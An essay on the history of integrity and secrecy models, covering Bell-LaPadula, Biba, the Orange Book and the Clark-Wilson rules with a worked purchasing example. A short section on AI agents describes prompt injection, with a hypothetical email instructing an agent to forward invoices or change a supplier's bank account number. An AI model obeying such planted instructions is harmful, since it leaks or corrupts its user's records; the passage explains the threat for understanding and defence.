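# The Clark-Wilson integrity model, its critique of military computer security, and AI agents

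## Secrecy, integrity and the rules built for classified data

The Clark-Wilson model is a set of rules for keeping business records correct. David Clark and David Wilson published it in 1987, when the best-known computer security rules came from the US military and were meant to keep classified information from people without clearance. They argued that a business's main worry is usually that someone will change its records by mistake or for gain, and they took their remedy from bookkeeping. A similar concern now arises with AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that send emails, run commands and edit files on a person's behalf. Judging either case requires some knowledge of the military rules, the attack that prompted them, and an earlier attempt to adapt them to protect the integrity of data.

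### Two things to protect

Confidentiality is the protection of information against disclosure to people who are not authorized to have it. Integrity is the protection of data against improper change, by error or fraud, including change by people who have every right to use the system. Sandhu, in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993), finds both in an ordinary payroll system. An employee who looks up the boss's salary breaks confidentiality, and an employee who raises his own salary breaks integrity. In a missile command the enemy might learn the target coordinates or might alter them. (Sandhu lists a third aim, availability, which for the payroll means that the paychecks come out on time. It plays little part in what follows.)

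Secrecy and integrity can fail independently. An employee who reads the boss's salary violates secrecy but leaves every record correct. One who raises his own pay violates integrity, though he may learn nothing new.

### The Trojan horse problem

Rules for secrecy are older than computers. During and after the Second World War, the NATO governments came to use a common scale for marking documents: Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. They gave officials clearances based on how carefully they had vetted them. According to Anderson, Stajano and Lee in *Security Policies*, "Secret" originally meant that a leak could lead to deaths, and "Top Secret" that it could lead to many. To read a document, an official needed a clearance at least as high as its marking. This rule is largely enough for paper, because a cleared official who copies a secret into an unclassified memo generally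 knows that he is doing it.

Most computer systems used a looser arrangement called discretionary control, in which a file's owner decides who else may use it. In Sandhu's example of its weakness, Tom wants Dick, but not Harry, to read his file called Private, so he gives only Dick permission. Dick can still copy the contents into a new file, which he owns, and let Harry read that.

Suppose, though, that Dick is loyal and would never do this, but Harry gives him a text editor. The editor does everything Dick needs, but whenever he opens Private, it also copies the file and gives Harry permission to read the copy. It can do this because a program runs with the permissions of the person who runs it. Software that has a useful visible function and a hidden one that exploits its user's authority is called a Trojan horse. Vetting Dick more thoroughly would not help, because he has done nothing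 wrong and has no way of noticing the copying.

Sandhu thinks it is hardly practical to require every program on the machine to be free of Trojan horses, at least if anyone wants real assurance of it. The alternative is to assume that programs may be hostile and limit what they can do. That takes mandatory control, a rule that the system enforces and no ordinary user can switch off or change. The rule also has to cover writing, because Dick's editor had the right to read Private and leaked it by writing the copy. This was not obvious at first. According to Anderson and colleagues, the Pentagon's worldwide command and control system had a primitive version of level-based control in the late 1960s but no rule on writing, and the discovery that a working system full of Top Secret data was open to Trojan horses caused some consternation.

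### The Bell-LaPadula rules

The standard answer is the Bell-LaPadula model, named after David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a research organisation under contract to the US Air Force. Their first report, *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), gave a general mathematical model of a secure computer, and later work added the rule on writing. In its familiar form, the model gives every file and every running program (a process) a level. A process's level can never exceed the clearance of the person it runs for. Two rules then apply.

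- No reading up: a process may read a file only if the level of the process is at least as high as the level of the file.
- No writing down: a process may write to a file only if the level of the file is at least as high as the level of the process.

Suppose a system has just two levels, secret and unclassified. Tom and Dick have secret clearance, Harry has none, and Private is a secret file. Harry cannot open Private, because that would be reading up. If Dick runs Harry's editor in a secret session, the editor can read Private and try to copy it for Harry. The system blocks an unclassified copy, because that would be writing down. The editor can create a secret copy and even grant Harry permission to read it, but Harry's processes still cannot read up. If Dick runs the editor in an unclassified session, it cannot open Private at all. The system therefore blocks every direct route to Harry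 without anyone having to inspect the editor.

The rule against reading up applies to both Dick and his software, but the rule against writing down applies only to the software. Dick may write an unclassified memo if he logs in at the unclassified level. The designers trusted cleared people not to leak secrets, but they did not extend that trust to programs.

The model's users knew it had gaps. If Harry also had secret clearance, the rules would not protect Tom, because they only stop information from flowing between levels. A Trojan horse can also send information without writing to any file, for example by seizing and releasing large amounts of memory in a pattern that an unclassified process can observe. Engineers call this a covert channel, and Sandhu says it can carry several million bits per second if nobody has tried to reduce the rate.

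Another difficulty concerned Bell and LaPadula's proof that a system which starts in a secure state and makes only permitted moves will stay secure. John McLean replied with an imaginary "System Z", in which an administrator temporarily declassifies any file a user asks for. Every read and write in System Z obeys the rules, yet unclassified users can read everything. Bell objected that relabelling was not a permitted move, and McLean answered that the model had never ruled it out. The solution was to require explicitly that labels stay fixed, or at least never change in a way that breaks the policy. The guarantee therefore depends on who can change the labels as well as on the two rules.

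The important gap for integrity is that the rule against writing down still allows writing *up*. An unclassified process can damage or destroy a secret file that it cannot read. Some systems prevent this by letting a process write only at its own level, but secrecy does not require this restriction, since damaging a file from a lower level discloses nothing.

### Labels and lattices

Real labels carry more than a level. Military practice adds categories, which mark the projects or sources a document concerns, and a reader needs all of them. A label is then a pair: a level *L* and a set of categories *C*. One label dominates another, meaning that it is at least as sensitive, under this condition:

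(*L*₁, *C*₁) dominates (*L*₂, *C*₂) exactly when *L*₁ ≥ *L*₂ and *C*₁ contains every member of *C*₂.

The reading and writing rules stay the same, except that "dominates" replaces "is at least as high as". For some pairs of labels, neither label dominates the other. For example, an official cleared to Top Secret with no categories cannot read a document marked Secret with the category Crypto, even though Secret is a lower level, and an official cleared for Secret and Crypto cannot read a Top Secret document with no categories.

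Labels ordered in this way form a lattice, a partially ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The least upper bound determines the label for combined data. If a Top Secret document in category A is combined with a Secret one in category B, the result must be labeled Top Secret with both A and B. The same structure works outside the military. In a personnel database with one category for salaries and another for medical records, a file that draws on both gets both labels, and only someone entitled to both may read it. A lattice model is any policy that gives data and users ordered labels like these and lets information flow between them only in the directions the order allows.

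The number of possible labels grows quickly. Four levels and eight categories give 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 combinations, though Sandhu cites an example from military practice that used only 21 of them. A more persistent problem is that labels tend to rise. Some systems raise a process's label each time it reads something more sensitive, and everything the process writes afterwards carries the higher label, even if no sensitive content went into it. Anderson and colleagues report that one such floating-label scheme failed because the labels rose too far and too fast.

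### Biba's inversion

Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, addressed integrity in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). His example is a database of interstate transport routes. Everyone should be able to read it, because many unimportant programs use it, but hardly anyone should be able to change it, because the military's logistics programs would depend on it in a national emergency. No secrecy label gives that result. If the database is marked unclassified, the Bell-LaPadula rules let any unclassified process write to it. If it is marked Top Secret, those processes can still write to it, and most of the people who need it can no longer read it.

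Biba proposed a separate set of integrity levels, which could even use the same names as the secrecy levels. An integrity level reflects the damage that sabotage would do, just as a secrecy level reflects the damage that disclosure would do. His "strict integrity" policy, now named after him, reverses both Bell-LaPadula rules.

- No reading down: a process may read a file only if the integrity level of the file is at least as high as that of the process.
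- No writing up: a process may write to a file only if the integrity level of the process is at least as high as that of the file.

A further rule stops a process from calling one of higher integrity, because an untrusted program could otherwise act through a trusted one.

In the example of Tom, Dick and Harry, suppose Private, Tom and Dick have high integrity and Harry has low integrity. Biba thought it reasonable to give people the same grade for secrecy and integrity, since someone trusted not to divulge information is unlikely to sabotage it. Harry's processes cannot alter Private, because that would be writing up. His editor is a low-integrity file, and MITRE counts running a program as reading it, so Dick's high-integrity processes cannot run the editor. Dick can run it in a low-integrity session, where it cannot change Private. Harry can now read Private, however, because Biba's rules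 do not protect secrecy.

The table sets out what the two policies permit when "high" means secret under Bell-LaPadula and trusted under Biba.

| Process | File | Bell-LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | read and write | read and write |
| High | Low | read only | write only |
| Low | High | write only | read only |
| Low | Low | read and write | read and write |

A system that used one label for both purposes would have to satisfy both columns, so each process could read and write only at its own level. With two independent labels, the policies can coexist. Sandhu points out that the two policies are mathematically the same except that the direction of flow is reversed, so a machine that can enforce either can enforce the other. This matters to later attempts to build commercial integrity out of lattices.

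Strict integrity is costly, because a trusted process cannot look at anything from a less trusted source, even to check it. Biba considered two softer versions. Under the low-water mark policy a process may read whatever it likes, but its own integrity level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read:

new level of process = min(old level of process, level of file read)

After reading one low-integrity file, the process can no longer write to high-integrity ones. Biba called this scheme's behaviour "rather disagreeable" because a program can lock itself out of files it needs partway through a job and must restart to regain access. His ring policy also allows all reading and blocks only writes to files of higher integrity, but it doesn't lower the process's level. Each trusted program must therefore check for itself that what it has read is sound.

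All three versions assume that someone outside the system has already established that the trusted programs work properly. The rules keep less trusted sources from corrupting those programs, but they do not detect a trusted program that is mistaken or malicious. Biba left that task to program verification.

### The Orange Book

By the early 1980s the Department of Defense wanted to buy secure computers from commercial manufacturers and needed a way to grade them. Its criteria, nicknamed the Orange Book, appeared in August 1983, and a revised edition became a formal standard (Department of Defense, 1985). The criteria have four divisions, and Division D is for systems that failed evaluation.

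Division C covers discretionary protection. Users must log in, owners control who shares their files, and from class C2 upwards the system keeps an audit log that traces actions to individuals. Tom's arrangement with Dick would satisfy division C and still be vulnerable to Harry's editor.

Division B adds mandatory control. Every process and file carries a label made of a level and a set of categories, and even systems in the lowest class, B1, must enforce the Bell-LaPadula rules on reading and writing. An access must satisfy both these rules and the discretionary permissions. Class B2 requires a search for covert storage channels. In class B3, the part of the system that enforces the policy must check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

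Division A contains a single class, A1, which adds no protective features to those of B3. To give more reason to believe that the system works, the developer must write a formal specification of the design and use formal methods to show that it agrees with the security policy. The move from C to B, by contrast, changes what the system prevents. The first machine to earn an A1 rating was Honeywell's SCOMP, which the military used for jobs such as letting mail pass from less secret networks to more secret ones but not the other way.

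The Department of Defense told manufacturers that the criteria put particular emphasis on preventing disclosure, but it also invited readers outside national security to consider whether the same requirements would suit all sensitive data, including the private sector's. Clark and Wilson answered that question for business in their 1987 paper. The government retired the Orange Book in December 2000 in favour of an international successor, the Common Criteria.

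### AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by making tool calls, which are requests for outside software to do something, such as send an email or run a command. The model writes the tool's name and the details of the request, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result as text before choosing its next step.

A prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that makes the agent follow instructions from someone other than its user. Suppose a user asks an agent to sort the morning's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. If the agent forwards them, the injection has caused a disclosure. If the instruction is instead to replace the bank account number in the supplier records, and the agent does so, the injection has caused an improper change.

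## Clark and Wilson's case that business needs a different policy

David Clark worked at MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, and David Wilson directed information security services at the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. They presented *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* at a symposium in Oakland in April 1987. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprinted the paper in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, with responses from a workshop that met that October to discuss it.

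### The argument

Clark and Wilson used "military" as shorthand for the Orange Book's policy against disclosure, and "commercial" for the policy a business needs for the computing that manages and accounts for its assets.

1. People can judge a security mechanism only against a policy, which says what the system must achieve and what threats it must resist.
2. The Orange Book's mechanisms serve a policy against disclosure.
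3. Where a business uses computers to manage its assets, its main aim is usually to prevent fraud and error.
4. Integrity is therefore often the highest priority in commercial data processing.
5. Businesses prevent fraud and error by restricting how staff may change records and by dividing the work among them.
6. The Orange Book's rules about labels do neither of these things.
7. A computer system for business therefore needs some mechanisms that are separate from the Orange Book's.

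Clark and Wilson qualify their claim with "often" and "some". Businesses also have secrets, and both policies need a way to check who a user is. Clark and Wilson would have liked one set of mechanisms to serve both policies, so that the military and business could share the cost of developing it.

### What bookkeepers already did

The controls in step 5 are much older than computers. Bookkeepers wrote in ink and corrected mistakes by adding a new entry instead of erasing the old one. The books therefore served as their own log, and any sign of erasure suggested fraud.

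Double entry added a check on the figures. When a shop pays a supplier the $400 it owes, the bookkeeper takes $400 off both the cash account and accounts payable, which records what the shop owes. If a clerk writes himself a check for $400 and records only the fall in cash, the books no longer balance, and anyone who checks them will notice. Recording a payment by double entry is an example of what Clark and Wilson call a well-formed transaction, which lets users change data only in constrained ways that keep it valid.

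A company's books can balance and still be false. One employee could order goods from a company that does not exist, record their arrival and approve the payment. The records would have internal consistency, meaning agreement with one another, but not external consistency, meaning agreement with the real world, because the goods would not be on the shelf. A computer usually cannot check the shelf. *Commercial Security*, a textbook account of the model, points out that people can count the stock and the money and compare them with the records.

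A count finds the problem only after it has happened. To make the fraud harder, businesses use separation of duty, in which one person authorizes the order, another records the delivery, another records the invoice and another authorizes the payment. A fictitious order then succeeds only if several people conspire. Because collusion would defeat this control, auditors certify a system on the assumption that nobody has colluded. Clark and Wilson admit that the assumption may look risky, but they say the method has worked well in practice. They also suggest choosing the people for an operation at random, so that would-be conspirators cannot count on working together.

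William Murray, a colleague of Wilson's at Ernst & Whinney who helped organise the workshop, explained in a position paper why computers made all this harder. Paper gave records some protection, because erasures showed, carbon copies went to different offices, and signatures and stamps recorded who had checked what. The shared disks of the 1960s had none of these properties. Their designers meant them to be reused, and a change left no mark, so the computer system now had to provide the controls that had come with paper.

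A business also had to control its programs. If one person can both write a payment program and run it on the real accounts, that person can decide what counts as a proper payment. Clark and Wilson's most basic separation rule therefore bars anyone who creates or certifies a well-formed transaction from executing it on live data.

### Controlling the program instead of the write

The two policies differ mainly in what permission to write means. Under the Orange Book, a user with permission to write a data item may write anything to it, whereas under the commercial policy the user may run only certain programs on it.

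Suppose a payroll clerk who enters staff hours wants to raise her own salary. If she and the payroll file have the same label, the Bell-LaPadula rules let her write to the file and do not restrict which figures she writes. Biba's rules have the same gap if she and the file have the same integrity level. The file's owner could take away her permission to write, but then she could not do her job.

Under the commercial policy, the clerk can run a program that adds hours to the payroll file, but only the personnel manager can run the program that changes rates of pay. Both programs write to the same file, so a list of who may write to it would not distinguish the clerk from the manager. The permission has to name a user, a program and the data. Donn Parker and Peter Neumann, who summarised the workshop for Katzke and Ruthberg, noted that the Orange Book works with pairs of users and data. They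 thought a lattice model could accommodate the program as a third term, although the Orange Book does not make it obvious how.

The military rules also assume that cleared people can be trusted but their software cannot, whereas separation of duty assumes that the person may be dishonest. Theodore Lee of Trusted Information Systems, a computer security firm, raised this difference in a paper for the workshop but was unsure whether it was fundamental or superficial.

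If the policy does not require trust in the clerk, it has to require trust in the programs she runs, because they are her only way to change the data. This is a serious drawback, because a faulty payroll program will corrupt the payroll even if every permission is correct. The Bell-LaPadula rules, by contrast, could contain Harry's text editor without anyone inspecting it. The workshop's group on granularity, which considered how finely to divide programs and data, suspected that the need to trust programs explained some of the security community's reservations. That community had traditionally held that no applications and only a few operating systems deserved trust. According to *Commercial Security*, programs with the necessary guarantees were very difficult and expensive to write, and no existing commercial system had them.

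### Why these controls are mandatory too

In the Orange Book, "mandatory" refers to controls based on labels. Clark and Wilson use the word more broadly, calling their controls mandatory because ordinary users cannot change the list of programs that may alter a data item or the list of people who may run a program. Otherwise, a payroll clerk barred from the pay-rate program could simply add herself to its list. As in the military, a separate staff manages these settings. Participants in the workshop agreed to use "mandatory" in this broader sense.

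Murray did not find the word very useful. He argued that even the military's mandatory controls depend on somebody's discretion, since a person has to classify the document and clear the user. He preferred to ask who makes each decision and when the system fixes it.

His examples came from IBM's Advanced Administrative System, begun in 1966. By the late 1980s it handled hundreds of thousands of business transactions a day for tens of thousands of users, mostly in sales. Some of its applications tried to separate duties automatically based on whether a user worked at headquarters or in the field. Exceptions soon arose. When an employee's job needed both kinds of authority, managers gave that employee two user identities, which weakened the control the rule was meant to improve.

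An early audit found many users with permissions that good practice would keep separate. The developers replied that managers should sort this out, but as the number of transaction types grew, no manager could know all the conflicts. IBM therefore built a "conflict matrix", a table in which the owner of each transaction type listed the others that the same person should not have. At first the table was meant only to advise managers. Later audits still found too many exceptions, so IBM changed the system to block conflicting permissions and let only certain security administrators override a block.

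These two episodes suggest that the system needed to enforce separation of duty, but that someone with the right authority also needed an official way to make exceptions, because managers made their own when there wasn't one.

Clark and Wilson were unsure how much the computer should enforce. In their comments after the workshop, they said they would prefer an experiment with mandatory separation of duty, but they also considered a system that only gave auditors tools to check how well management had separated the work. They acknowledged that the necessary lists are much more complicated than a security label, so more depends on the people who set them up.

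### How good was the evidence?

Clark and Wilson first pointed to RACF, ACF2 and CA-TopSecret, software packages that many businesses used to control access to data on IBM mainframes. Government evaluators had recently given all three C ratings, meaning they lacked the mandatory controls of the higher divisions, but industry regarded them as rather effective. Clark and Wilson inferred that industry saw its security requirements differently from how the Orange Book described them.

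This is good evidence that many businesses could manage without military labels. It is much weaker evidence that they wanted well-formed transactions, because a C rating does not show that a product provides them. The customers may also have bought the best packages available or been unwilling to pay for anything stronger. Clark and Wilson offer no figures to show that the packages were effective.

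Their second example was Multics, a Honeywell operating system that the Department of Defense had rated B2. Multics had labels for military use and a separate mechanism, called protection rings, that could ensure that only authorized programs changed a database. The example shows that one system can contain both kinds of control and that its builders found a use for each. It leaves open whether a single mechanism could do both jobs, and several people at the workshop argued that military mechanisms could.

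Murray's account of the IBM system is probably better evidence than either of these. IBM had started building the system two decades before the paper appeared. Users could change data only through defined transactions, and programmers worked on a separate system with test data. Murray thought this tended to validate the model, since the system followed the rules before anyone had written them down. But it is a single case, described by a colleague of Wilson's. It shows that a large company thought these controls were worth building, but not how much fraud or error they prevented.

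Clark and Wilson's claim that integrity usually comes first compares the risk of disclosure with the risk of fraud and error, but they do not report how much businesses lost through either. This is the main gap in their case, and the workshop's participants noticed related ones. The group on assurance, which asked how anyone could be confident that a system met the rules, wanted to know how to estimate the insurance premium for a system that followed them and protected assets of known value. Another group wanted to test the model against all known experience of loss, but in three days it could only recommend that someone develop a method.

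The assurance group also questioned the authority behind the rules. The Orange Book drew on presidential directives and Defense Department regulations, while Clark and Wilson relied on something closer to common law. The group recommended collecting written requirements from accounting standards, stock exchange rules, aviation regulations and military directives, and checking the model against them.

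Accounting practice supports part of the argument. Businesses would hardly have divided up work and kept double-entry books for so long if they were not worried about fraud and error. But this does not show that they worried more about fraud than about secrecy. A company whose value lies in an unpatented formula might reasonably put secrecy first and still keep ordinary accounts. The claim that preventing fraud matters more is most convincing for accounting systems, and Clark and Wilson mostly confined it to such systems.

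### Were "military" and "commercial" the right labels?

The workshop met from 27 to 29 October 1987 at Bentley College in Waltham, Massachusetts. Its 38 participants included computer security researchers, system designers, consultants and security managers from large companies. The National Computer Security Center, the government body responsible for the Orange Book, co-sponsored it. The organisers originally wanted a consensus on integrity rules for commercial data processing, but later dropped the word "commercial" so that the rules could apply to any organisation that cared about integrity.

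The assurance group thought the label "excessively narrow". It pointed out that the same rules could govern quality engineering, or the authentication of commands in a military system. A system built to keep secrets also needs internal integrity, because anyone who can tamper with its protective software can defeat it. Ten years earlier, Biba had illustrated the military's need for integrity with the example of a database of transport routes.

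The granularity group went further and rejected the idea that military and commercial systems had substantively different requirements. It wanted one model that gave equal standing to confidentiality, integrity and continuity (keeping the system available). It thought the earlier modellers had considered integrity just as important as confidentiality but had found a solution only for confidentiality.

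Other writers explained the military emphasis on secrecy differently. Landwehr's earlier survey of security models discussed military ones because, he wrote, the need for computer security had so far been more apparent in the military. Ware (1987), in *Computer Security Policy Issues*, a talk that RAND published, pointed to the handling of paper. Having access to a paper document means having it in one's hands, so the defence world concentrated on who could get hold of classified material. It had only rudimentary audit trails and no concept of an automated process working on a user's behalf. If Ware is right, military policy grew out of guarding paper documents and commercial policy out of keeping paper accounts, although the armed forces also keep accounts and businesses also guard documents.

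Clark and Wilson largely accepted the objection. In their comments for Katzke and Ruthberg, they wrote that the distinction between military and commercial practice should not be central to developing the model, because both worlds need integrity and control of disclosure. They had framed the paper as a contrast because the only formal security model available, the lattice model, came from the military. They had hoped to make it more likely that a single system would be useful to both, but some readers mistakenly concluded that they thought the military did not care about integrity.

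The concession weakens the claim about what businesses in particular need, but it barely affects the claim about mechanisms. An army has the same problem as a bank if permission to write a payroll file allows any change to it. It is therefore more useful to ask what could go wrong with a particular set of data than to ask who owns it.

Robert Courtney, a security consultant, thought even this kind of question would not lead to a general policy. In comments that Stuart Katzke collected for the workshop report, he compared integrity to honesty or cleanliness, which people can pursue only after deciding what they mean in a particular setting. His example was a seven-digit local telephone number. Only the first three digits need to be right to show roughly where a person lives, but all seven need to be right to call them.

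Courtney therefore wanted people to work out how good the data had to be for each application, and how to check that it was. He divided integrity into data quality and assurance. Data quality included accuracy, completeness, precision, timeliness and confidentiality, while assurance meant that users knew about any deficiencies. His definition was much broader than Clark and Wilson's, and he did not treat secrecy as a competing aim. He also warned against building a general integrity policy into commercial products, because he thought no policy could be both narrow enough to implement affordably and broad enough to suit all the ways customers used their machines.

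Courtney's warning is reasonable for any universal definition of valid data, but it counts for less against Clark and Wilson's mechanisms, which let each business decide what its own programs should accept. The computer can restrict who runs the pay-rate program without a general definition of a correct salary. Someone still has to make sure the program is correct, and Courtney argues that this work will differ from one application to the next.

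The discussion continued at a second workshop in January 1989. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity*, Courtney supplied a draft paper for participants to criticise. Clark and Wilson presented a paper on how their model had evolved, and Robert Jueneman, who had also attended the first workshop, presented one on integrity controls for "Military and Commercial Applications".

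## The nine rules of the model, worked through a purchase

Clark and Wilson turned two bookkeeping controls, well-formed transactions and separation of duty, into nine rules for a computer system. Five rules require people to judge programs and staff, and four require the system to make checks automatically. To see how the rules work, suppose a firm buys 100 parts at $12 each, and four employees handle the order, the delivery, the invoice and the payment.

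### The data and the programs

Clark and Wilson divide data into two kinds. A constrained data item (CDI) is data that the integrity policy covers. This firm's CDIs are its accounts and its files of orders, deliveries and invoices. An unconstrained data item (UDI) is data outside the policy, such as anything an employee types or an invoice that arrives from a supplier.

Two kinds of procedure work on the CDIs. A transformation procedure, or TP, is the software version of a well-formed transaction, a program that someone has certified to take CDIs from one valid state to another. An integrity verification procedure, or IVP, checks that all the CDIs are in a valid state, for example by balancing the books.

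Each organisation decides for itself what "valid" means. Young, in *The Clark-Wilson Model*, uses the example of a bank, where the money on hand at the start of the day, plus deposits and minus withdrawals, should equal the money on hand at the end. The firm buying parts might set two conditions:

1. Cash + Stock = Unbilled + Payables + Owners' stake.
2. Every delivery on file matches an order, every invoice matches a delivery, and every payment matches an invoice that the firm had not already paid.

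In the first condition, Cash and Stock are what the firm owns. Unbilled is the value of deliveries that the supplier has not yet invoiced, Payables is the total of unpaid invoices, and the owners' stake is what would remain if the firm paid all its debts.

### The rules

The certification rules, marked C, are for people to apply.

- C1. Every IVP must properly confirm that all CDIs are in a valid state at the time it runs.
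- C2. Every TP must leave the CDIs in a valid state if they were in a valid state when it started. For each TP, the security officer lists the sets of CDIs for which someone has certified this, in the form (TP, {CDI₁, CDI₂, …}).
- C3. The list of permissions in E2 must meet the firm's requirements for separation of duty.
- C4. Every TP must write enough information to a log for someone to reconstruct what it did. The log is itself a CDI, and TPs can only add to it.
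- C5. A TP that takes a UDI as input must perform a valid transformation or none at all, whatever the UDI contains.

The enforcement rules, marked E, are for the system to apply.

- E1. The system keeps the list from C2 and ensures that only a TP can change a CDI, and only a CDI on the list for that TP.
- E2. The system keeps a list of access triples, in the form (user, TP, {CDI₁, CDI₂, …}), and allows a user to run a TP on a set of CDIs only if a triple permits it.
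- E3. The system authenticates every user who tries to run a TP.
- E4. Only someone with the authority to certify programs and permissions may change the lists that connect TPs to CDIs and users to TPs. Anyone who can certify an item may not have the right to execute it.

The E rules are the same for any organisation, while the C rules bring in whatever is particular to one business.

### Buying the parts

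The firm starts with $5,000 in cash, no stock and no debts, so the owners' stake is $5,000. Before the purchase, someone other than the four employees certifies four programs and enters these triples.

| User | TP | CDIs |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Order | orders, log |
| Storekeeper | Receive | orders, deliveries, Stock, Unbilled, log |
| Invoice clerk | Bill | orders, deliveries, invoices, Unbilled, Payables, log |
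| Treasurer | Pay | orders, deliveries, invoices, Payables, Cash, log |

A triple includes the CDIs that a program only reads. Pay, for example, reads the order and the delivery to check that they agree with the invoice.

The buyer runs Order, which changes no account because the firm owes nothing yet. When the parts arrive, the storekeeper counts them and runs Receive, which adds $1,200 to both Stock and Unbilled. The supplier's invoice comes a few days later, and the invoice clerk runs Bill, which moves the debt from Unbilled to Payables. The treasurer then runs Pay, which takes $1,200 off both Payables and Cash. The log now has four entries.

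| Entry | User | TP | Input | Changes to the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer | Order | 100 parts at $12 | none |
| 2 | Storekeeper | Receive | order 1, 100 parts | Stock +$1,200, Unbilled +$1,200 |
| 3 | Invoice clerk | Bill | order 1, $1,200 | Unbilled −$1,200, Payables +$1,200 |
| 4 | Treasurer | Pay | order 1 | Payables −$1,200, Cash −$1,200 |

The books balance after every step. After the delivery, the firm has $6,200 in cash and stock and owes $1,200. After the payment, it has $3,800 in cash and $1,200 in stock and owes nothing. The owners' stake is $5,000 throughout.

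None of the nine rules requires these steps to happen in sequence. Clark and Wilson pointed out that a firm can enforce a sequence only by recording the purchase's progress in a CDI and writing each program to check that record. Pay must therefore contain its own code to check for a matching purchase order, delivery and invoice. They saw this as a weakness because it hides the policy inside the program instead of making it an explicit rule for the system to enforce.

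Limits that depend on the amount have the same problem. The workshop's assurance group gave the example of a business that requires one signature on checks under $1,000 and two on larger ones. Under that policy, the payment for the parts would need a second signature. But a triple does not include an amount, so Pay itself would have to require the second signature.

### Two frauds and a mistake

Suppose the storekeeper steals 20 parts, worth $240, and wants to hide the theft. He opens the ledger in a text editor and tries to reduce Stock from $1,200 to $960. E1 prevents this because nobody has certified the editor to work on Stock. He may change Stock only through Receive, and Receive records only deliveries that match an order.

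The invoice clerk wants the firm to pay a company he has invented. The Bill program accepts an invoice only if it matches an order and a delivery, so the clerk tries to create both by running Order and Receive. E2 stops him because no triple lets him run either program. But if the list of triples gave him all four programs, he could complete the fraud. To prevent this, C3 requires someone to check that the list keeps the jobs separate.

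An honest mistake can get past both E1 and E2. If the invoice clerk types $12,000 for a $1,200 invoice, he is still allowed to run Bill on these accounts, and Bill is still allowed to change them. C5 stops the error by requiring Bill to handle any input safely. Bill compares the figure with the order and the delivery, finds that 100 parts at $12 should cost $1,200, and rejects the entry.

E2 also depends on E3. The invoice clerk could create the false records if he could log in as the buyer and the storekeeper, or if the firm had given him extra accounts under other names. Clark and Wilson acknowledged that a computer cannot detect that two accounts belong to one person, and suggested requiring two people to register a user.

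C4 does not prevent any of these things, but it lets the firm find out who did what. The workshop's groups disagreed about how much the log should be used for. The audit group wanted to use it for recovering lost data, spotting threats and billing as well as for investigations. The granularity group worried about relying on a log that each program writes for itself, since a faulty program may also write a faulty log. According to William Murray's paper for the workshop, the security software in IBM's Advanced Administrative System separately recorded who started and finished each transaction, and its database software recorded every change to the data. IBM could therefore trace a change without relying on the program that made it.

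### Why the records stay valid

Clark and Wilson's argument that the records stay valid resembles mathematical induction. Let *S*₀ be the state of the CDIs when someone runs the IVP, *S*₁ their state after the next TP, and so on.

- *S*₀ is valid, because the IVP has confirmed it (C1).
- If *Sₖ* is valid, then *Sₖ₊₁* is valid, because the only thing that can change the CDIs is a TP (E1), and a TP that starts from a valid state ends in one (C2).
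- Therefore *Sₙ* is valid for every *n*.

In the example, the IVP would confirm that the books balance before the purchase. Each of the four programs keeps them balanced, so they still balance after the payment. Examining each program once is enough, so nobody has to examine the whole history of the accounts.

The argument depends on TPs running one at a time. A TP may leave the data in an invalid state while it is working, so another TP that starts before it finishes may begin with invalid data. Suppose the treasurer pays $1,200 for the parts while a colleague pays a $500 electricity bill. Both copies of Pay read a cash balance of $5,000. One writes back $3,800, and then the other overwrites this with $4,500. The firm has spent $1,700, but its cash account has fallen by only $500.

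Clark and Wilson say in a footnote that most modern database systems already make programs appear to run one after another, even when they overlap. The assurance group still complained that the model omitted this topic. In its view, the mechanisms that keep programs from interfering with each other are extra TPs and CDIs, which need certifying like the rest because the integrity of the data depends on them.

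The argument also covers only internal consistency. If 90 parts arrive and the storekeeper types 100, every program can work correctly and the books will balance, but the Stock account will be wrong by $120. Clark and Wilson rely on separation of duty and the IVP for agreement with the real world.

### Why E1 is redundant and why the authors kept it

Clark and Wilson admit that E1 is formally unnecessary. Removing the user from an access triple leaves a TP and its CDIs, which is the same information that E1's list contains. A system that enforces the triples therefore also enforces E1, provided that the triples contain only certified combinations.

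Clark and Wilson kept E1 to make it clear that there are two problems to solve, since E1 protects internal consistency and E2 helps to protect external consistency. They also kept it to save space. If the firm had 40 storekeepers, E2 alone would need 40 triples that each repeated the same five CDIs. With both rules, one E1 entry can list the CDIs for Receive, and each storekeeper's E2 entry can use a wild card in their place. E1 is then no longer redundant in practice, because the E2 entries do not specify which data a program may touch.

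IBM's system divided the information in much the same way. Each type of record had a list of the transactions that could use it, and each user had a list of the transactions they could run. Murray argued that the two lists together satisfied E2 as long as a transaction used the same data for everyone. But a sales office, for example, could enter orders only for its own branch, so the order transaction had to look up the user's branch.

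The audit group wanted to delete E1, C3 and E4 because they thought E2 covered them all. This is reasonable for E1 but less so for C3, because E2 makes the system follow the list, while C3 requires the list to be a good one. A list that gave the invoice clerk all four programs would satisfy E2 but not C3.

### Why C5 governs all incoming data

All new information in the accounts starts as a UDI. The buyer types the order, the storekeeper types the number of parts, and the supplier sends the invoice from outside the firm. C5 therefore applies to every program that takes in new information. The rule is demanding because the program must behave properly for every possible input, including ones its author did not expect.

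Clark and Wilson considered this a major advantage over Biba's model. They noted that both models have low-integrity and high-integrity data, which in their model are UDIs and CDIs. But in Biba's model, only a security officer or a specially trusted process can raise data from the low level to the high level. Clark and Wilson called this "clearly unrealistic", since entering data is the most common thing a business system does. In their model, the security officer certifies the method for accepting the data, and ordinary employees can then use it routinely.

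Murray described how this worked at IBM. Each transaction first checked the format and content of the input, for instance that an account number existed. It then translated codes back into something the user would recognise, so a clerk who typed a customer number would see the customer's name and address and have to confirm that this was the right customer. Finally, the program displayed a summary of the whole transaction and changed the database only after the user approved it. Checking early also saved money. In another paper for the workshop, Murray cited a National Bureau of Standards estimate that a keystroke error costs a dime to correct if the user notices at once and up to two dollars after the database has changed.

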